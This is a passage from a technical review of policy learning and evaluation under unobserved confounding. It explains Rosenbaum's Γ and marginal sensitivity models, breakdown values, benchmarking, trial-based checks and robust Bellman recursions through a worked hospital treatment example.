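The new estimators are also less sensitive to errors in their inputs. The formula needs the propensities and the cut-off points in the outcome distribution. The analyst has to estimate both, and inserting those estimates directly would carry their errors into the bound. The two papers add a correction to each record that cancels the leading part of these errors. Jin and colleagues can therefore use flexible machine-learning methods, even ones that need almost sixteen times as much data to halve their error. The strongest guarantee for the earlier method requires propensity estimates whose error halves with only four times as much data, which in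 practice means that the analyst must have chosen the right simple model. The new estimators are also *efficient*, meaning that in large samples they have the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve.

Jin and colleagues derive their formula for continuous outcomes, where ties are not a problem. The running example has yes-or-no outcomes, so the correction matters. The cut-off falls among 350 patients who all recovered, and the uncorrected formula gives all of them the lowest weight. At Γ = 1.5, it puts the worst-case value at 58.3%, which would suggest that treating everyone might be worse than current practice. The correction adds 4.2 points, giving the correct value of 62.5%.

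*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* uses simulations to measure how much learned policies improve on random treatment when the assumed confounding strength, Γ, equals the true one. The paper's new method outperformed two alternatives at the higher levels of confounding, but not at Γ = 2. There, it gained 1.12 on the outcome scale, slightly less than the 1.21 for Kallus and Zhou's method and the 1.31 for standard weighting, which ignores hidden confounding. At Γ = 4, the new method gained 1.00, compared with 0.70 for Kallus and Zhou's method and 0.60 for standard weighting. At Γ = 8, the gains were 0.66, 0.22 and 0.07, in the same order.

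Part of this advantage comes from the methods' different objectives rather than better estimation. The new method maximises the worst-case value, while the older one maximises the worst-case gain over a baseline and reverts to that baseline when Γ is large. This favours the new method, which never reverts, in simulations where an active policy is better than the baseline. The same difference affects a test on data from a trial of stroke treatments, in which the researchers created confounding by deleting certain patients and hiding blood pressure from the data. The older method soon reverted to its baseline as Γ rose, while the new one did best at Γ = 24.

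Jin and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because one of their methods also maximises the worst-case gain over "treat no one". In their simulations, the share of people treated fell gradually as the assumed Γ rose, but it fell steeply under Kallus and Zhou's method. Jin and colleagues attribute the steeper fall to that method's looser bound.

Sharp bounds for each policy do not guarantee a sharp comparison between two policies. For comparisons with a fixed baseline, *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* subtracts the baseline's best case from the candidate's worst case. This is the double counting that makes a policy look different from itself. Jin and colleagues avoid it by bounding the effect of treatment and applying that bound only where the two policies differ:

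Worst-case gain = E[ τ⁻(X) · max(π(X) − π₀(X), 0) − τ⁺(X) · max(π₀(X) − π(X), 0) ]

Here π(X) and π₀(X) are the probabilities of treatment under each policy, and τ⁻ and τ⁺ are the lowest and highest possible treatment effects for patients with chart X. At Γ = 1.5, the treatment effect is at least 62.5 − 58.3 = 4.2 points. The coin-flipping copy of the doctors treats half the patients, so "treat everyone" gains at least 4.2 / 2 = 2.1 points over it. Subtracting separate bounds for the two policies instead gives a lower bound of −4.2 points, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that the copy might be better.

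Even with sharp bounds, a modest Γ can leave few people for whom treatment is shown to be beneficial. Jin and colleagues analysed 9,223 applicants in the National Job Training Partnership Act study, an American trial of training for disadvantaged adults. When they assumed no hidden confounding, the learned policy assigned training to nearly everyone. At Γ = 1.5, the lower limit on the effect of training was negative for nearly all applicants, so the method that maximises worst-case gain over no training selected almost nobody. When they instead maximised worst-case value and allowed the policy to leave the choice to applicants, it left the choice to 98.5% of them.

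### The test on hormone therapy

Kallus and Zhou test their method on data from the Women's Health Initiative, whose observational study and randomised trial disagreed about the effect of hormone replacement therapy on the heart. The therapy relieves menopausal symptoms such as hot flushes, but prescriptions fell by 80% after the trial.

One common explanation for the disagreement is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise more and eat better. The records did not capture those habits, so their benefits looked like effects of the therapy. Confounding may also have made the therapy look less effective at relieving symptoms, because doctors were more likely to prescribe it to women whose symptoms were severe.

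This pair of studies allows an unusual test, in which a learner can fit a policy to the confounded observational records and then use the trial data to estimate how well it would have worked. After removing incomplete records, Kallus and Zhou had 48,458 women from the observational study and 13,594 from the trial. The treatment was oestrogen plus progestin, and the baseline was to treat no one.

The outcome was only partly real. It combined each woman's actual systolic blood pressure with an invented bonus for receiving the therapy, which stood for its other benefits. With the sign reversed so that higher is better:

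Outcome = −(systolic blood pressure) + bonus × (1 if treated, 0 if not)

Kallus and Zhou varied the bonus from 0.5 to 1.5 units of blood pressure so that the therapy could be bad for almost everyone, good for almost everyone, or good for some women and bad for others. They compared their method with two that assume no hidden confounding, one based on inverse propensity weighting and the other on estimated treatment effects.

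When the bonus was small, treating no one was probably the best policy. The standard weighting method still treated some women and did harm, while the robust method avoided this by staying close to the baseline. At mid-range bonuses, from about 0.7 to 1, the effect of treatment varied among women. At a bonus of 0.93, for example, both standard methods did worse than treating no one, but the robust method did better for some values of Γ. At these mid-range bonuses, the robust method tended to treat younger women, which fits the medical view that the therapy carries more risk for older women, whose arteries may already contain plaques.

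When the bonus exceeded about 1, the therapy helped almost everyone, so even the confounded weighting method did well because it treated many women. The more cautious robust method still defaulted to treating no one and lost much of the available benefit.

The test shows that the method can prevent harm from real confounding, which simulations cannot show. But the confounding that misled doctors concerned heart disease, whereas the outcome here was blood pressure plus an invented bonus. The best method also changed when the bonus moved by less than one unit of blood pressure. The analysts could see which values of Γ worked only because they had the trial. A hospital with only its own records would not know whether caution would help its patients or be a mistake.

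### Bounds from an instrument

An instrument can narrow the interval without any limit on Γ. It must affect outcomes only through the treatment and be unrelated to the hidden factors. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* gives two standard examples: random assignment in a trial where some people don't comply, and genetic variants, which parents pass on to their children by chance.

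The job-training study is an example of imperfect compliance. A lottery decided who was eligible for training, but the applicants decided whether to take part. Of 6,133 eligible people, 4,015 did so, as did 43 of the 3,090 who were not eligible. If everyone in the eligible group had trained, the share who would have found a job is uncertain only because we don't observe that outcome for the 35% who stayed away. Because the lottery made the two groups alike on average, the range of possible values for the eligible group applies to all applicants. We can use the ineligible group to estimate what would have happened without training, since that outcome is missing only for the 1% who trained.

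For a yes-or-no outcome such as having a job, the interval for the average effect of training is therefore at most 36 percentage points wide, compared with 100 without the lottery. The width depends on how closely people followed their assignment. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl derived the sharp version of these bounds, which can be narrower.

Researchers often go further and assume that eligibility never discourages anyone from training. They can then determine from the data the average effect among people who train only if they are eligible. Jin and colleagues point out that this average is of limited use for choosing a policy, since nobody can identify those people in advance. Good instruments are also hard to find. Hospital records, for example, may contain no variable that influenced treatment but was unrelated to patients' health.

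When an instrument is available, bounds based on it can lead to very different advice. In the job-training study, a rule based on the lottery recommended training for about 96% of applicants, while the worst-case-gain rule at Γ = 1.5 recommended it for almost none. Part of the difference arises because the worst-case-gain rule withholds training whenever it might do harm, whereas the lottery-based rule compares the possible harm with the benefit that people might miss.

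## Choosing how much hidden confounding to guard against

At Γ = 1.5, treating everyone does at least 2.5 percentage points better than current practice, but at Γ = 2 it could do 5 points worse. The logged data fit both values equally well, so the hospital needs other evidence about Γ, such as clinicians' knowledge of how they chose treatments or the results of a trial.

### The breakdown value

We can look for the Γ at which the guaranteed gain disappears, instead of choosing Γ and computing the gain. In *Hidden yet quantifiable*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) credit this field of research to a 1959 paper on smoking by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues. Cornfield and colleagues asked how strongly an unrecorded trait would have to be associated with both smoking and lung cancer to explain the link between them.

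In the worst case for "treat everyone", each of the 150 treated patients who did not recover represents Γ untreated patients. So 150Γ of the 500 untreated patients would not have recovered with treatment, and the rest would have. Adding the 350 logged recoveries gives:

Worst-case recoveries = 350 + (500 − 150Γ) = 850 − 150Γ

Current practice achieves 600 recoveries. The two are equal when 150Γ = 250, so the breakdown value is 1.67.

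The looser, normalised calculation gives the 150 patients a weight of 1 + Γ each and the 350 who recovered a weight of 1 + 1/Γ, then divides by the total weight:

Worst-case value = 350(1 + 1/Γ) / [150(1 + Γ) + 350(1 + 1/Γ)] = 350 / (350 + 150Γ)

This equals 60% when 350 + 150Γ = 583.3, so the breakdown value is 1.56.

In the worst case at a value of 1.67, 600 of the 1,000 patients would recover with treatment, and the doctors treated 350 of them, or 58%. Of the 400 who would not recover with treatment, they treated 150, or 37.5%. To judge whether 1.67 is credible, the hospital can ask its clinicians whether they could have picked out the right patients that well using only information they never recorded.

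The choice is easy when the breakdown value is very high. In *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) give the example of a policy that beats the baseline up to a value of 10, so only an enormous hidden influence on treatment could overturn the result. A value of 1.67 is much harder to interpret. *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (2023) argues more generally that such values are of limited use by themselves, because researchers can't easily tell whether a value is high or low when the confounder is unobserved.

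The calculation that gave 1.67 also treats the recovery rates in the sample as exact. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024) write in *Calibrated sensitivity models* that researchers often report the value at which the confidence interval first includes zero. For our hospital, that value would be lower than 1.67.

### Benchmarking against recorded variables

Analysts can use the recorded variables to judge how strong a hidden confounder might be. In the usual procedure, described by Bruns-Smith and Zhou, the analyst predicts each patient's treatment from the full chart, predicts it again with one variable removed, and divides one set of odds by the other. Repeating this for every variable shows how much each one changes the odds of treatment. If smoking is the strongest recorded influence and changes the odds by a factor of 3, a clinician who believes that no hidden factor matters more than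 smoking might set Γ = 3.

Suppose doctors decide whom to treat from two signs, fever and a grey complexion, but record only fever. Half the patients have each sign, independently of the other. Doctors treat 80% of patients with both signs, 50% of those with one and 20% of those with neither. The charts show that they treated 65% of patients with fever and 35% of those without, which are odds of 1.86 and 0.54. If fever were removed from the charts, every patient would appear to have a 50% chance of treatment, or odds of 1. Removing fever therefore changes each patient's apparent odds by a factor of 1.86, which is the benchmark from fever.

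In the hormone therapy data from the Women's Health Initiative, Kallus and Zhou found that removing a variable usually changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. The exceptions were variables such as age that strongly predicted treatment. They conclude that anyone who believes the hidden factors are less informative than age should worry about confounding within that range. (Since Γ limits increases and decreases alike, a factor of 0.8 corresponds to Γ = 1.25.)

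Bruns-Smith and Zhou did the same with intensive-care records of patients with sepsis. The 90% quantile of their benchmarks was 1.42 and the 99% quantile was 2.48. If our hospital's charts gave these figures, its breakdown value of 1.67 would look safe with a limit of 1.42 but not with 2.48. The sensitivity model requires the limit to hold for every patient, which is a reason to use the higher figure, since about a tenth of the benchmarks from recorded variables already exceed 1.42.

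Removing one variable at a time can also make the benchmarks too small. If a chart contains two similar measures of blood pressure, removing either one changes little because the other takes its place. McClean and colleagues therefore suggest removing related variables as a group. They also build the benchmark into the model by assuming that hidden confounding is at most some multiple of measured confounding. A multiple of 1 means that the hidden factors are no stronger than the chosen recorded ones. This method can account for sampling error in the benchmark, and doing so may make a conclusion look more or less robust.

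But a hidden factor may not resemble the recorded ones. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses that benchmarks imply no limit on the actual confounder unless we make the strong assumption that it is interchangeable with the recorded variables. In the vasopressin study, for example, benchmarks from blood pressure and laboratory results would not show how much the source of the infection influenced treatment.

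Bruns-Smith and Zhou defend benchmarking by arguing that large datasets probably include the most important influences on treatment, such as vital signs in intensive care. This is plausible for some decisions but not others, so people who know how doctors made those decisions need to judge whether it holds.

Benchmarks can mislead even when that judgement is right. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) gives an example in which a researcher correctly judges how strong the hidden factor is relative to a recorded one, yet the benchmark still understates the bias. Something similar happens in the ward with two signs. Fever and a grey complexion influence the doctors equally, but the benchmark of 1.86 is too low a limit for Γ. Patients with fever have average odds of treatment of 1.86, while those who also look grey have odds of 4, which is 2.15 times as high. The benchmark is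 too small because the charts mix grey patients with the others, which pulls the treatment rates towards 50% and makes fever look less influential than it is.

*Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) describes problems with common benchmarking practice and derives formal bounds for confounders as strong as a recorded variable. The method measures a confounder's strength by the share of variation it explains, so a hospital can't simply convert the results into values of Γ. A hospital that uses ordinary benchmarks should choose a Γ somewhat above them.

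### Calibration plots

Even if the hospital knows how much confounding to guard against, it doesn't have to train the policy at that exact value. Kallus and Zhou propose a calibration plot for choosing the training value. The analyst trains one policy at each of a series of Γ values, then computes each policy's worst-case gain at the other values without retraining. This produces one curve per policy, which falls as the assumed confounding increases and crosses zero at that policy's breakdown value. (Kallus and Zhou plot losses, so their curves rise.)

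In the hormone therapy data, a policy trained for a confounding level of 1.05 could do much worse than treating no one if the true level was only 1.1 to 1.2. Training at 1.14 protected against harm up to about 1.2 and gave up little gain if the confounding was weaker. If a policy's worst-case gain is still positive at its training level, the confounding can be somewhat stronger before that gain falls to zero, so the policy can be safe beyond that level.

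The analyst evaluates the policies on the same records used to train them, which tends to make the policies look better than they are. Also, "safe" here means no worse than treating no one, so our hospital would need to plot the curves for the gain over its doctors' decisions instead.

### Testing Γ against a trial

If a small randomised trial of the treatment already exists, it can show that a proposed Γ is too low. De Bartolomeis and colleagues use the trial to estimate the average treatment effect, then use the observational records to compute the interval for that effect at the proposed Γ. They reject that Γ if the trial estimate is outside the interval by more than sampling error can explain. The smallest Γ that the test does not reject is a lower confidence bound on the true strength of the confounding.

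We can apply the same idea to the recovery rate under treatment. Suppose an earlier trial gave the drug to 200 similar patients, chosen at random, and 110 recovered, a rate of 55% with a 95% interval from 48.1% to 61.9%. At Γ = 1.5, the hospital's records imply a recovery rate of at least 62.5%, which is above this interval, so the trial contradicts that value of Γ. The worst-case rate is 85 − 15Γ percent, which falls to 61.9% at Γ = 1.54. The trial therefore gives a lower bound of 1.54 on Γ, ignoring sampling error in the hospital's records.

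The trial alone would not show whether treating everyone beats the current 60%, because its interval includes 60%. But the hospital could no longer justify treating everyone by assuming Γ = 1.5. Only values of Γ between 1.54 and 1.67 would still support deployment, and the trial's central estimate of 55% corresponds to Γ = 2.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested their method on the Women's Health Initiative data, where they knew of a strong hidden confounder, the time since a woman started hormone therapy. They compared the lower bound from the trial with the breakdown value of the observational result, once for all women and once excluding previous users of the therapy.

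| Outcome | Women included | Breakdown value | Lower bound from trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | All | 1.164 | 1.224 |
| Heart disease | No previous users | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Stroke | All | 1.172 | 1.207 |
| Stroke | No previous users | 1.017 | 1.052 |

If the lower bound exceeds the breakdown value, the confounding is strong enough to overturn the observational result. This was true in every row except heart disease without previous users. A test for any confounding would have rejected that result too, because its lower bound of 1.009 is above 1. Passing the breakdown comparison is only weak support for the result, because a hidden factor that changed the odds of treatment by just 2% could still overturn it.

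The 1.224 also slightly exceeds the highest level at which Kallus and Zhou's policy was safe, about 1.2. The two analyses used different outcomes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that their choice left little room for error.

The test assumes that, among patients with the same chart, the treatment has the same average effect in the trial as in the records. If it doesn't, the difference may look like confounding. The test can also miss confounding that makes the treatment look better in one group and worse in another, because these errors cancel in the average. *Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2024) addresses this second problem with a test for bias within subgroups. The confounding could still be arbitrarily strong for kinds of patients whom the trial did not include.

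A value of Γ can be too low even if a trial fails to reject it. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a trial cannot provide a useful upper limit on confounding without further assumptions. Suppose the bias is small for every kind of patient. No test can reliably use a finite trial to distinguish this case from one in which the bias is huge for a sufficiently rare kind of patient and the same for everyone else.

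The proof does not apply if we assume that bias changes smoothly between similar patients. Fawkes and colleagues develop a method based on one such assumption, but in their simulations its 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 79% of the time.

### Comparing values from different models

Rosenbaum's Γ limits how much the odds of treatment can differ between two patients with the same chart, while the marginal model limits how far one patient's odds can be from the average. In the running example's worst case at the breakdown value, the odds of treatment are 350/250 = 1.4 for patients who would recover with treatment and 150/250 = 0.6 for those who would not. The average odds are 1, so the largest departure from average is a factor of 1/0.6 = 1.67, which is the breakdown value in the marginal model. The ratio between the two groups is 1.4/0.6 = 2.33, which is the breakdown value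 in Rosenbaum's model. If the hospital has a benchmark of 1.86 from the marginal model, the correct comparison is with 1.67, and the policy fails because its breakdown value is below the benchmark. Comparing the benchmark with 2.33 would make the policy look safe.

The data also cannot determine which model is right. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2025) propose choosing between measures by their mathematical properties. They study linear regression, where many measures compare the importance of unrecorded and recorded variables, and researchers often treat a value of 1 as meaning equal importance. They consider a set of variables divided at random into equal recorded and unrecorded halves. With many variables, a sensible measure should be close to 1, but they prove that the most widely used measure can approach any number. Researchers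 who use 1 as the cut-off may therefore draw the wrong conclusion about robustness.

A hospital cannot determine from this work what Γ should be, but it should at least avoid mixing scales by using the same model and the same chart variables for the benchmarks, the breakdown value and any trial-based check.

### Fixing Γ in advance

An analyst who already knows the breakdown value can choose a Γ above or below it to get the result they want, and the choice may still look principled. In the sepsis example, the 90% quantile would support deployment and the 99% quantile would not, and an analyst could defend either. McClean and colleagues acknowledge that their own multiple is "open to potential abuse", because an analyst can make the result look robust by choosing weak recorded variables for the comparison.

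The hospital can reduce this risk by fixing Γ before anyone sees the candidate policy's result. This is practical because an analyst can do the benchmarking from the charts and treatment decisions, without seeing outcomes. Meanwhile, clinicians can list what they noticed but did not record and judge how strongly it affected their choices. The hospital can then write down the sensitivity model, the variables or groups to remove, the quantile to use and any extra allowance for stronger hidden factors.

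The plan should also cover trial evidence. A trial can show that the chosen Γ is too low but not that it is high enough, so its result may justify raising Γ but should not be used to lower it.

Fixing Γ in advance keeps the analyst from choosing it to suit the result, but the value may still be wrong. If the hospital commits to 1.5 and the true value is 2, the policy may do harm. So the hospital should publish the breakdown value along with the verdict. A clinician who thinks 1.5 is too low can then see that the case for treating everyone fails once Γ exceeds 1.67.

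## Decisions over time and partly observed states

In the examples so far, doctors made one decision per patient. In intensive care, they may change a drug dose every few hours, and each change affects the patient's condition at the next decision. If unrecorded information influences every decision, the interval for a new policy's value can widen quickly as the number of decisions grows.

The right response to a wide interval depends on its cause. The hospital may lack enough records of the courses of treatment the policy would choose, a justified assumption about how hidden factors behave over time, or data on variables that influenced the decisions. More records of the same kind solve only the first problem.

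### How small biases multiply

Suppose an illness lasts ten days and doctors treat half the patients each day. To evaluate a policy of treating everyone every day, inverse propensity weighting uses only the patients whom doctors treated on all ten days, and multiplies their daily weights. Each daily weight is 2, so each of these patients has a total weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the daily choices were independent, we would expect only about one such patient among 1,000, so the estimate would depend on almost no data.

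Hidden confounding adds to this uncertainty. With Γ = 1.2, each day's weight can range from 1.83 to 2.2, a factor of 1.2. Over ten days, the total weight can range from 429 to 2,656, a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2.

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can mislead, using a treatment that has no effect. To put numbers on the example, suppose that half the patients will recover whatever the doctors do and the other half will not. Each day, doctors have about a 55% chance (odds of 1.2) of treating a patient who will recover and a 45% chance (odds of 1/1.2) of treating one who won't. Among patients treated on all ten days, those who recover outnumber the others by 6.2 to 1, so 86% recover. Among patients never treated, only 14% do. Even with unlimited data, standard off-policy evaluation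 would estimate that treating patients every day instead of never leads to 72 more recoveries per hundred, when the true difference is zero.

### Confounding at one known decision

The bounds are much tighter if hidden factors influenced only one decision and we know which one. Namkoong and colleagues give the example of antibiotics for sepsis. When a patient arrives, an unrecorded condition such as undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis and so affect whether doctors give antibiotics. They assume that the team then follows standard protocols based on recorded vital signs and laboratory results. Only the weight for the first decision is therefore uncertain, and they limit it with Rosenbaum's Γ rather than the marginal model's parameter.

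A crude lower bound multiplies the weight of every negative outcome by Γ and divides the weight of every positive outcome by Γ. Suppose that only the first decision in the running example is confounded, and that later care already follows the protocol the candidate policy would use. Recovery counts as 1 and anything else as 0, so the crude bound is the estimate of 70% divided by Γ, or 46.7% at Γ = 1.5.

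Namkoong and colleagues improve on this by leaving the logged outcomes of the treated patients alone and bounding only how the untreated patients would have fared. They fit a pessimistic average, κ, to the treated patients' outcomes by minimising:

Σᵢ cᵢ · (Yᵢ − κ)², where cᵢ = Γ if Yᵢ is below κ, and 1 otherwise

Errors on patients who did worse than κ get Γ times the weight, which lowers κ. With 350 recoveries among 500 treated patients, the solution is κ = 350 / (350 + 150Γ), or 60.9% at Γ = 1.5. The value of treating everyone is then at least 35 + 50 × 0.609 = 65.4%, a gain of 5.4 percentage points over current practice. This gain falls to zero at Γ = 2.33, the breakdown value we found earlier on Rosenbaum's scale. The crude bound falls to 60% at Γ = 1.17.

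The calculation is a form of regression, so ordinary machine-learning software can fit κ as a function of a long recorded history. The calculation needs only one regression for each action available at the confounded step, instead of one for every possible sequence of later actions.

Namkoong and colleagues tested the method in a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions. They compared giving antibiotics at the start with withholding them, with both policies acting optimally afterwards. When the true confounding level was 5, their bounds showed that giving antibiotics was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. The crude bounds became inconclusive at Γ = 1.75, so an analyst who knew the true level could have reached the right conclusion only with Namkoong and colleagues' bounds.

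The other test used a simulator of communication therapy for children with autism who speak very little. One policy began with language therapy and added a speech-generating device after 12 weeks for children who responded slowly. The other used the device from the start. With no confounding in the data, the new method supported the first policy up to Γ = 2.78, compared with 1.32 for the crude bound. In another version, the first policy was worse, but confounding made it look better. The new bounds at Γ = 2 correctly showed that confounding alone could explain its apparent advantage.

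When an interval is wide in this setting, the main reason is a missing variable, which the hospital might capture by recording why doctors give or withhold antibiotics on arrival. With longer courses of treatment, a lack of data also becomes a problem. Namkoong and colleagues found that beyond about ten steps, too few records matched the policy they wanted to evaluate. Their method also does not extend easily to several confounded decisions, because the optimisation problem loses the convexity that makes it tractable.

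### Fresh hidden factors and robust Bellman recursions

Doctors may instead use different unrecorded information at each step. A confounder is *memoryless* if, once we know the patient's current chart, the past doesn't help us predict it. Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest a patient's momentary distress as an example, but think socio-economic status is unlikely to qualify because medical records rarely contain enough information about it. Frailty persists, so it qualifies only if the chart reflects it well.

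If confounders are memoryless, we can bound each step separately and combine the results by working backwards from the last decision. This is a robust version of the *Bellman recursion*, the standard way to compute the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. At each step, we know from the log how often each next state followed an action. Under the marginal sensitivity model, the true probability of that next state is the logged one multiplied by a factor between these limits:

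Lower limit: e + (1 − e)/Γ

Upper limit: e + Γ(1 − e)

Here e is the propensity of the action. The recursion chooses the worst probabilities within the limits that still add up to one.

Suppose that in the running example, doctors decide whether to treat each patient on each of two days, and that each day they treat half the patients in each state. Of those treated on the first day, 60% are stable on the second. With a second treatment, 90% of the stable patients and 40% of the unstable ones recover. The standard estimate for treating everyone on both days is therefore 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%, the same as before.

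At Γ = 1.5, the limits are 0.83 and 1.25. The calculation works backward from the second day, when the share of stable patients who fail to recover can rise from 10% to 12.5%, so 87.5% recover. Among unstable patients, recovery can fall from 40% to 33.3%. On the first day, the share of patients who become unstable can rise from 40% to 50%. In the worst case, the policy's value is 0.5 × 87.5% + 0.5 × 33.3% = 60.4%.

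If current practice still achieves 60%, the guaranteed gain is 0.4 points, compared with 2.5 for a single decision. The breakdown value falls from 1.67 to 1.53. But the recursion gives a much tighter bound than multiplying the limits for the two days. Multiplying them would let the share who do not recover rise by a factor of 1.25², from 30% to 46.9%, so the lower end of the gain would be −6.9 points. Both calculations use the same records and Γ, but the recursion also assumes that confounders are memoryless.

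The illness also affects how fast the interval widens as the number of steps grows. Bruns-Smith and Zhou analyse a simple model where a patient's next health score is a multiple of the current one plus random noise. If the effects of a disturbance fade over time, the allowance for confounding grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. If the effects persist at full strength, it can grow with the square of that number, and if they increase, it can grow exponentially.

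### Testing whether confounders are memoryless

The hospital can partly check this assumption. If a hidden factor persists, older records will usually help predict what happens next, even when we know the current chart. Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions, confounders are memoryless exactly when older records add nothing to predictions of the next state or the next action. One of those conditions rules out coincidences in which two effects of the hidden factor cancel and so can't be detected in the log.

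They applied a version of this test to intensive-care records of sepsis patients. Adding the previous state improved predictions of the next state at 13 of 17 time steps, and adding the state before that improved them at 8 of 16. They found no clear improvement from going back further, and estimated that a third earlier state could reduce the prediction error by at most 2.4%, so they included two earlier states in each patient's description. Passing the test does not prove that confounders are memoryless, and adding more history makes it harder to find comparable patients. If the test fails, Bruns-Smith and Zhou recommend measuring more variables or using methods for partly observed states.

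Larger values of Γ also require more data, because the bound then depends on rarer bad outcomes. In a simulation with 5,000 records, the mean squared error of the estimated value rose from 0.29 at Γ = 1 to 2.7 at Γ = 15. Without a correction for errors in the estimated cut-off between bad outcomes and the rest, the error rose to 433.

Another of their simulations shows why a robust policy still has to be compared with current practice. Each patient receives five treatment decisions, and a hidden factor stays the same from one step to the next 85% of the time, so the memoryless assumption is false. The standard learning method favored an aggressive treatment and scored −2.34. The robust method scored −1.86 at Γ = 3, and −1.64 when it also used the previous state. But the reward rules imply that the simulated doctors, who could see the hidden factor, scored about −1.1, and giving everyone the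 moderate treatment would have scored 0. The robust policy was better than the standard one, but replacing the doctors with it would have made care worse.

In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) bound the long-run average reward of a policy that runs indefinitely. They compare the time patients spend in each recorded state under the new policy and under current practice, and assume that the ratio does not depend on the hidden factor. Their interval is sharp, but computing it exactly is practical only with few states. They call their assumption memoryless confounding and give a fixed trait such as socio-economic status as an example that satisfies it, whereas Bruns-Smith and Zhou give the same trait as an example that usually violates theirs. A hospital therefore has to check the precise assumption behind a method rather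 than rely on its name.

### Worst-case learning without a limit on Γ

A recursion is possible even without Γ if rewards have a known minimum and confounders are fresh at each step. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use what they call a causal Bellman equation. Leaving out their discount for later rewards, the lower bound for taking action a in state s is:

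Q(s, a) = e(a | s) · [average logged reward + average V of the next state] + (1 − e(a | s)) · [lowest possible reward + lowest V of any state]

V is the lower bound on a state's value when the learner chooses its best action there. The first part of the equation uses the logged results for cases where the behaviour policy took action a. For the remaining cases, the equation assumes the worst reward and the worst next state.

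In the two-day example, the lower bound on the second day is 45% for stable patients and 20% for unstable patients. On the first day it is 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 20% = 27.5%, far below the 60% that doctors achieve. Like the single-decision bounds without Γ, this bound cannot exceed the value of current practice. The interval is wide because the method assumes little structure.

The equation can still help a learner choose between actions. Li and colleagues tested it on 12 Atari video games in which an expert player saw the whole screen while the learner saw only part of it. In Pong, for example, the expert hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner. A learner who could not see the opponent would overestimate the value of centre shots.

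On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the new method averaged 1.04 across the 12 games and beat the expert in 7 of them. A standard algorithm, the deep Q-network, averaged 0.10 with demonstrations from the same expert.

This success may not carry over to hospitals. The researchers hid features that the expert attended to, but in some games a player doesn't need those features to win. In Pong, for example, the opponent always follows the same strategy, so tracking the ball is enough. The researchers could also measure each policy's performance by playing the game, whereas a hospital would have only the lower bound.

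### When the exact value can be estimated

Kausik and colleagues ask what any algorithm could achieve with unlimited data. In their setting, hidden factors affect a patient's next state, while rewards depend only on recorded information. Each of the H steps has a reward between 0 and 1, so a policy's value is between 0 and H.

| Hidden factor | Limit on confounding | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
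| Fresh at each step | Γ slightly above 1 | Only an interval, whose width can grow in proportion to H and to Γ − 1 |
| Fresh at each step | None | Only an interval, which can cover almost the whole range from 0 to H |
| Persists or depends on the past | Γ = 1 | A standard method can be wrong by an amount proportional to H |
| Fixed for each patient | None | The exact value, if the records reveal which patients share the same hidden factor |

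The limits for fresh confounders apply to every algorithm. Kausik and colleagues also prove that their methods' lower bounds fall below the true value by at most an amount proportional to (Γ − 1)H². This maximum gap grows faster than the unavoidable error, so better algorithms might still narrow some intervals.

When a hidden factor persists over time, fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method, can fail even if Γ = 1, which means that the doctors ignored the factor. The method assumes that the current chart contains everything relevant from the past. When a persistent factor makes that assumption false, the estimated value can grow only with the logarithm of H, while the true value grows in proportion to H. More patients would not remove this error, because it comes from the assumption. Weighting each patient's whole history would avoid it, since the logged choices are unconfounded, but may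 require an impractical number of records.

An unrecorded factor that never changes is easier to handle, because its effects show up throughout a patient's record. Suppose some patients have an unrecorded genetic condition that makes their blood pressure respond differently to a drug. With enough readings per patient, an algorithm can sort patients into groups that respond alike, evaluate the policy in each group, and average the results, weighted by group size. This requires long records, groups that respond in detectably different ways, and enough examples of the relevant actions in each group. The analyst also has to specify the number of groups.

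Kausik and colleagues tested their approach in a sepsis simulator by hiding whether each patient had diabetes. With 60 steps per patient, it was much more accurate than methods that ignored the hidden factor. A wide interval in this setting may mean that each patient's record is too short. A clinic that follows patients for years could fix that, but an intensive-care unit might not be able to, however many patients it treats.

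### Partly observed states and proxies

In many illnesses, the hidden factor is the patient's changing condition, and the chart contains only noisy readings of it. In a *confounded partially observable decision process*, the doctor's action depends on this true state, but the candidate policy can use only recorded observations and past actions. The true state and the action determine the distributions of the reward and the next state.

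Noisy recorded readings can sometimes make up for the missing state, but this requires two kinds of *proxy*. The first, Z, may influence the doctor's choice but can affect the outcome only through the true state and the action. The second, W, may be related to the outcome but must not affect the action or be affected by it. Only the true state may link the two proxies.

Suppose that, unknown to the hospital, half of its 1,000 patients are robust and half are frail. Doctors treat 75% of the robust patients and 25% of the frail ones. Among those treated, 80% of the robust patients and 40% of the frail ones recover. The log still contains 350 recoveries among 500 treated patients. But treating everyone would have a value of (80% + 40%)/2 = 60%, so the apparent gain of 10 points is entirely due to confounding.

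Let Z be the patient's temperature on arrival and W a blood sample taken before treatment but analysed later. Each is normal for 75% of robust patients and 25% of frail ones. The hospital would see this among the treated patients:

| Temperature on arrival | Blood sample normal | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70% | 76% |
| Abnormal | 50% | 60% |

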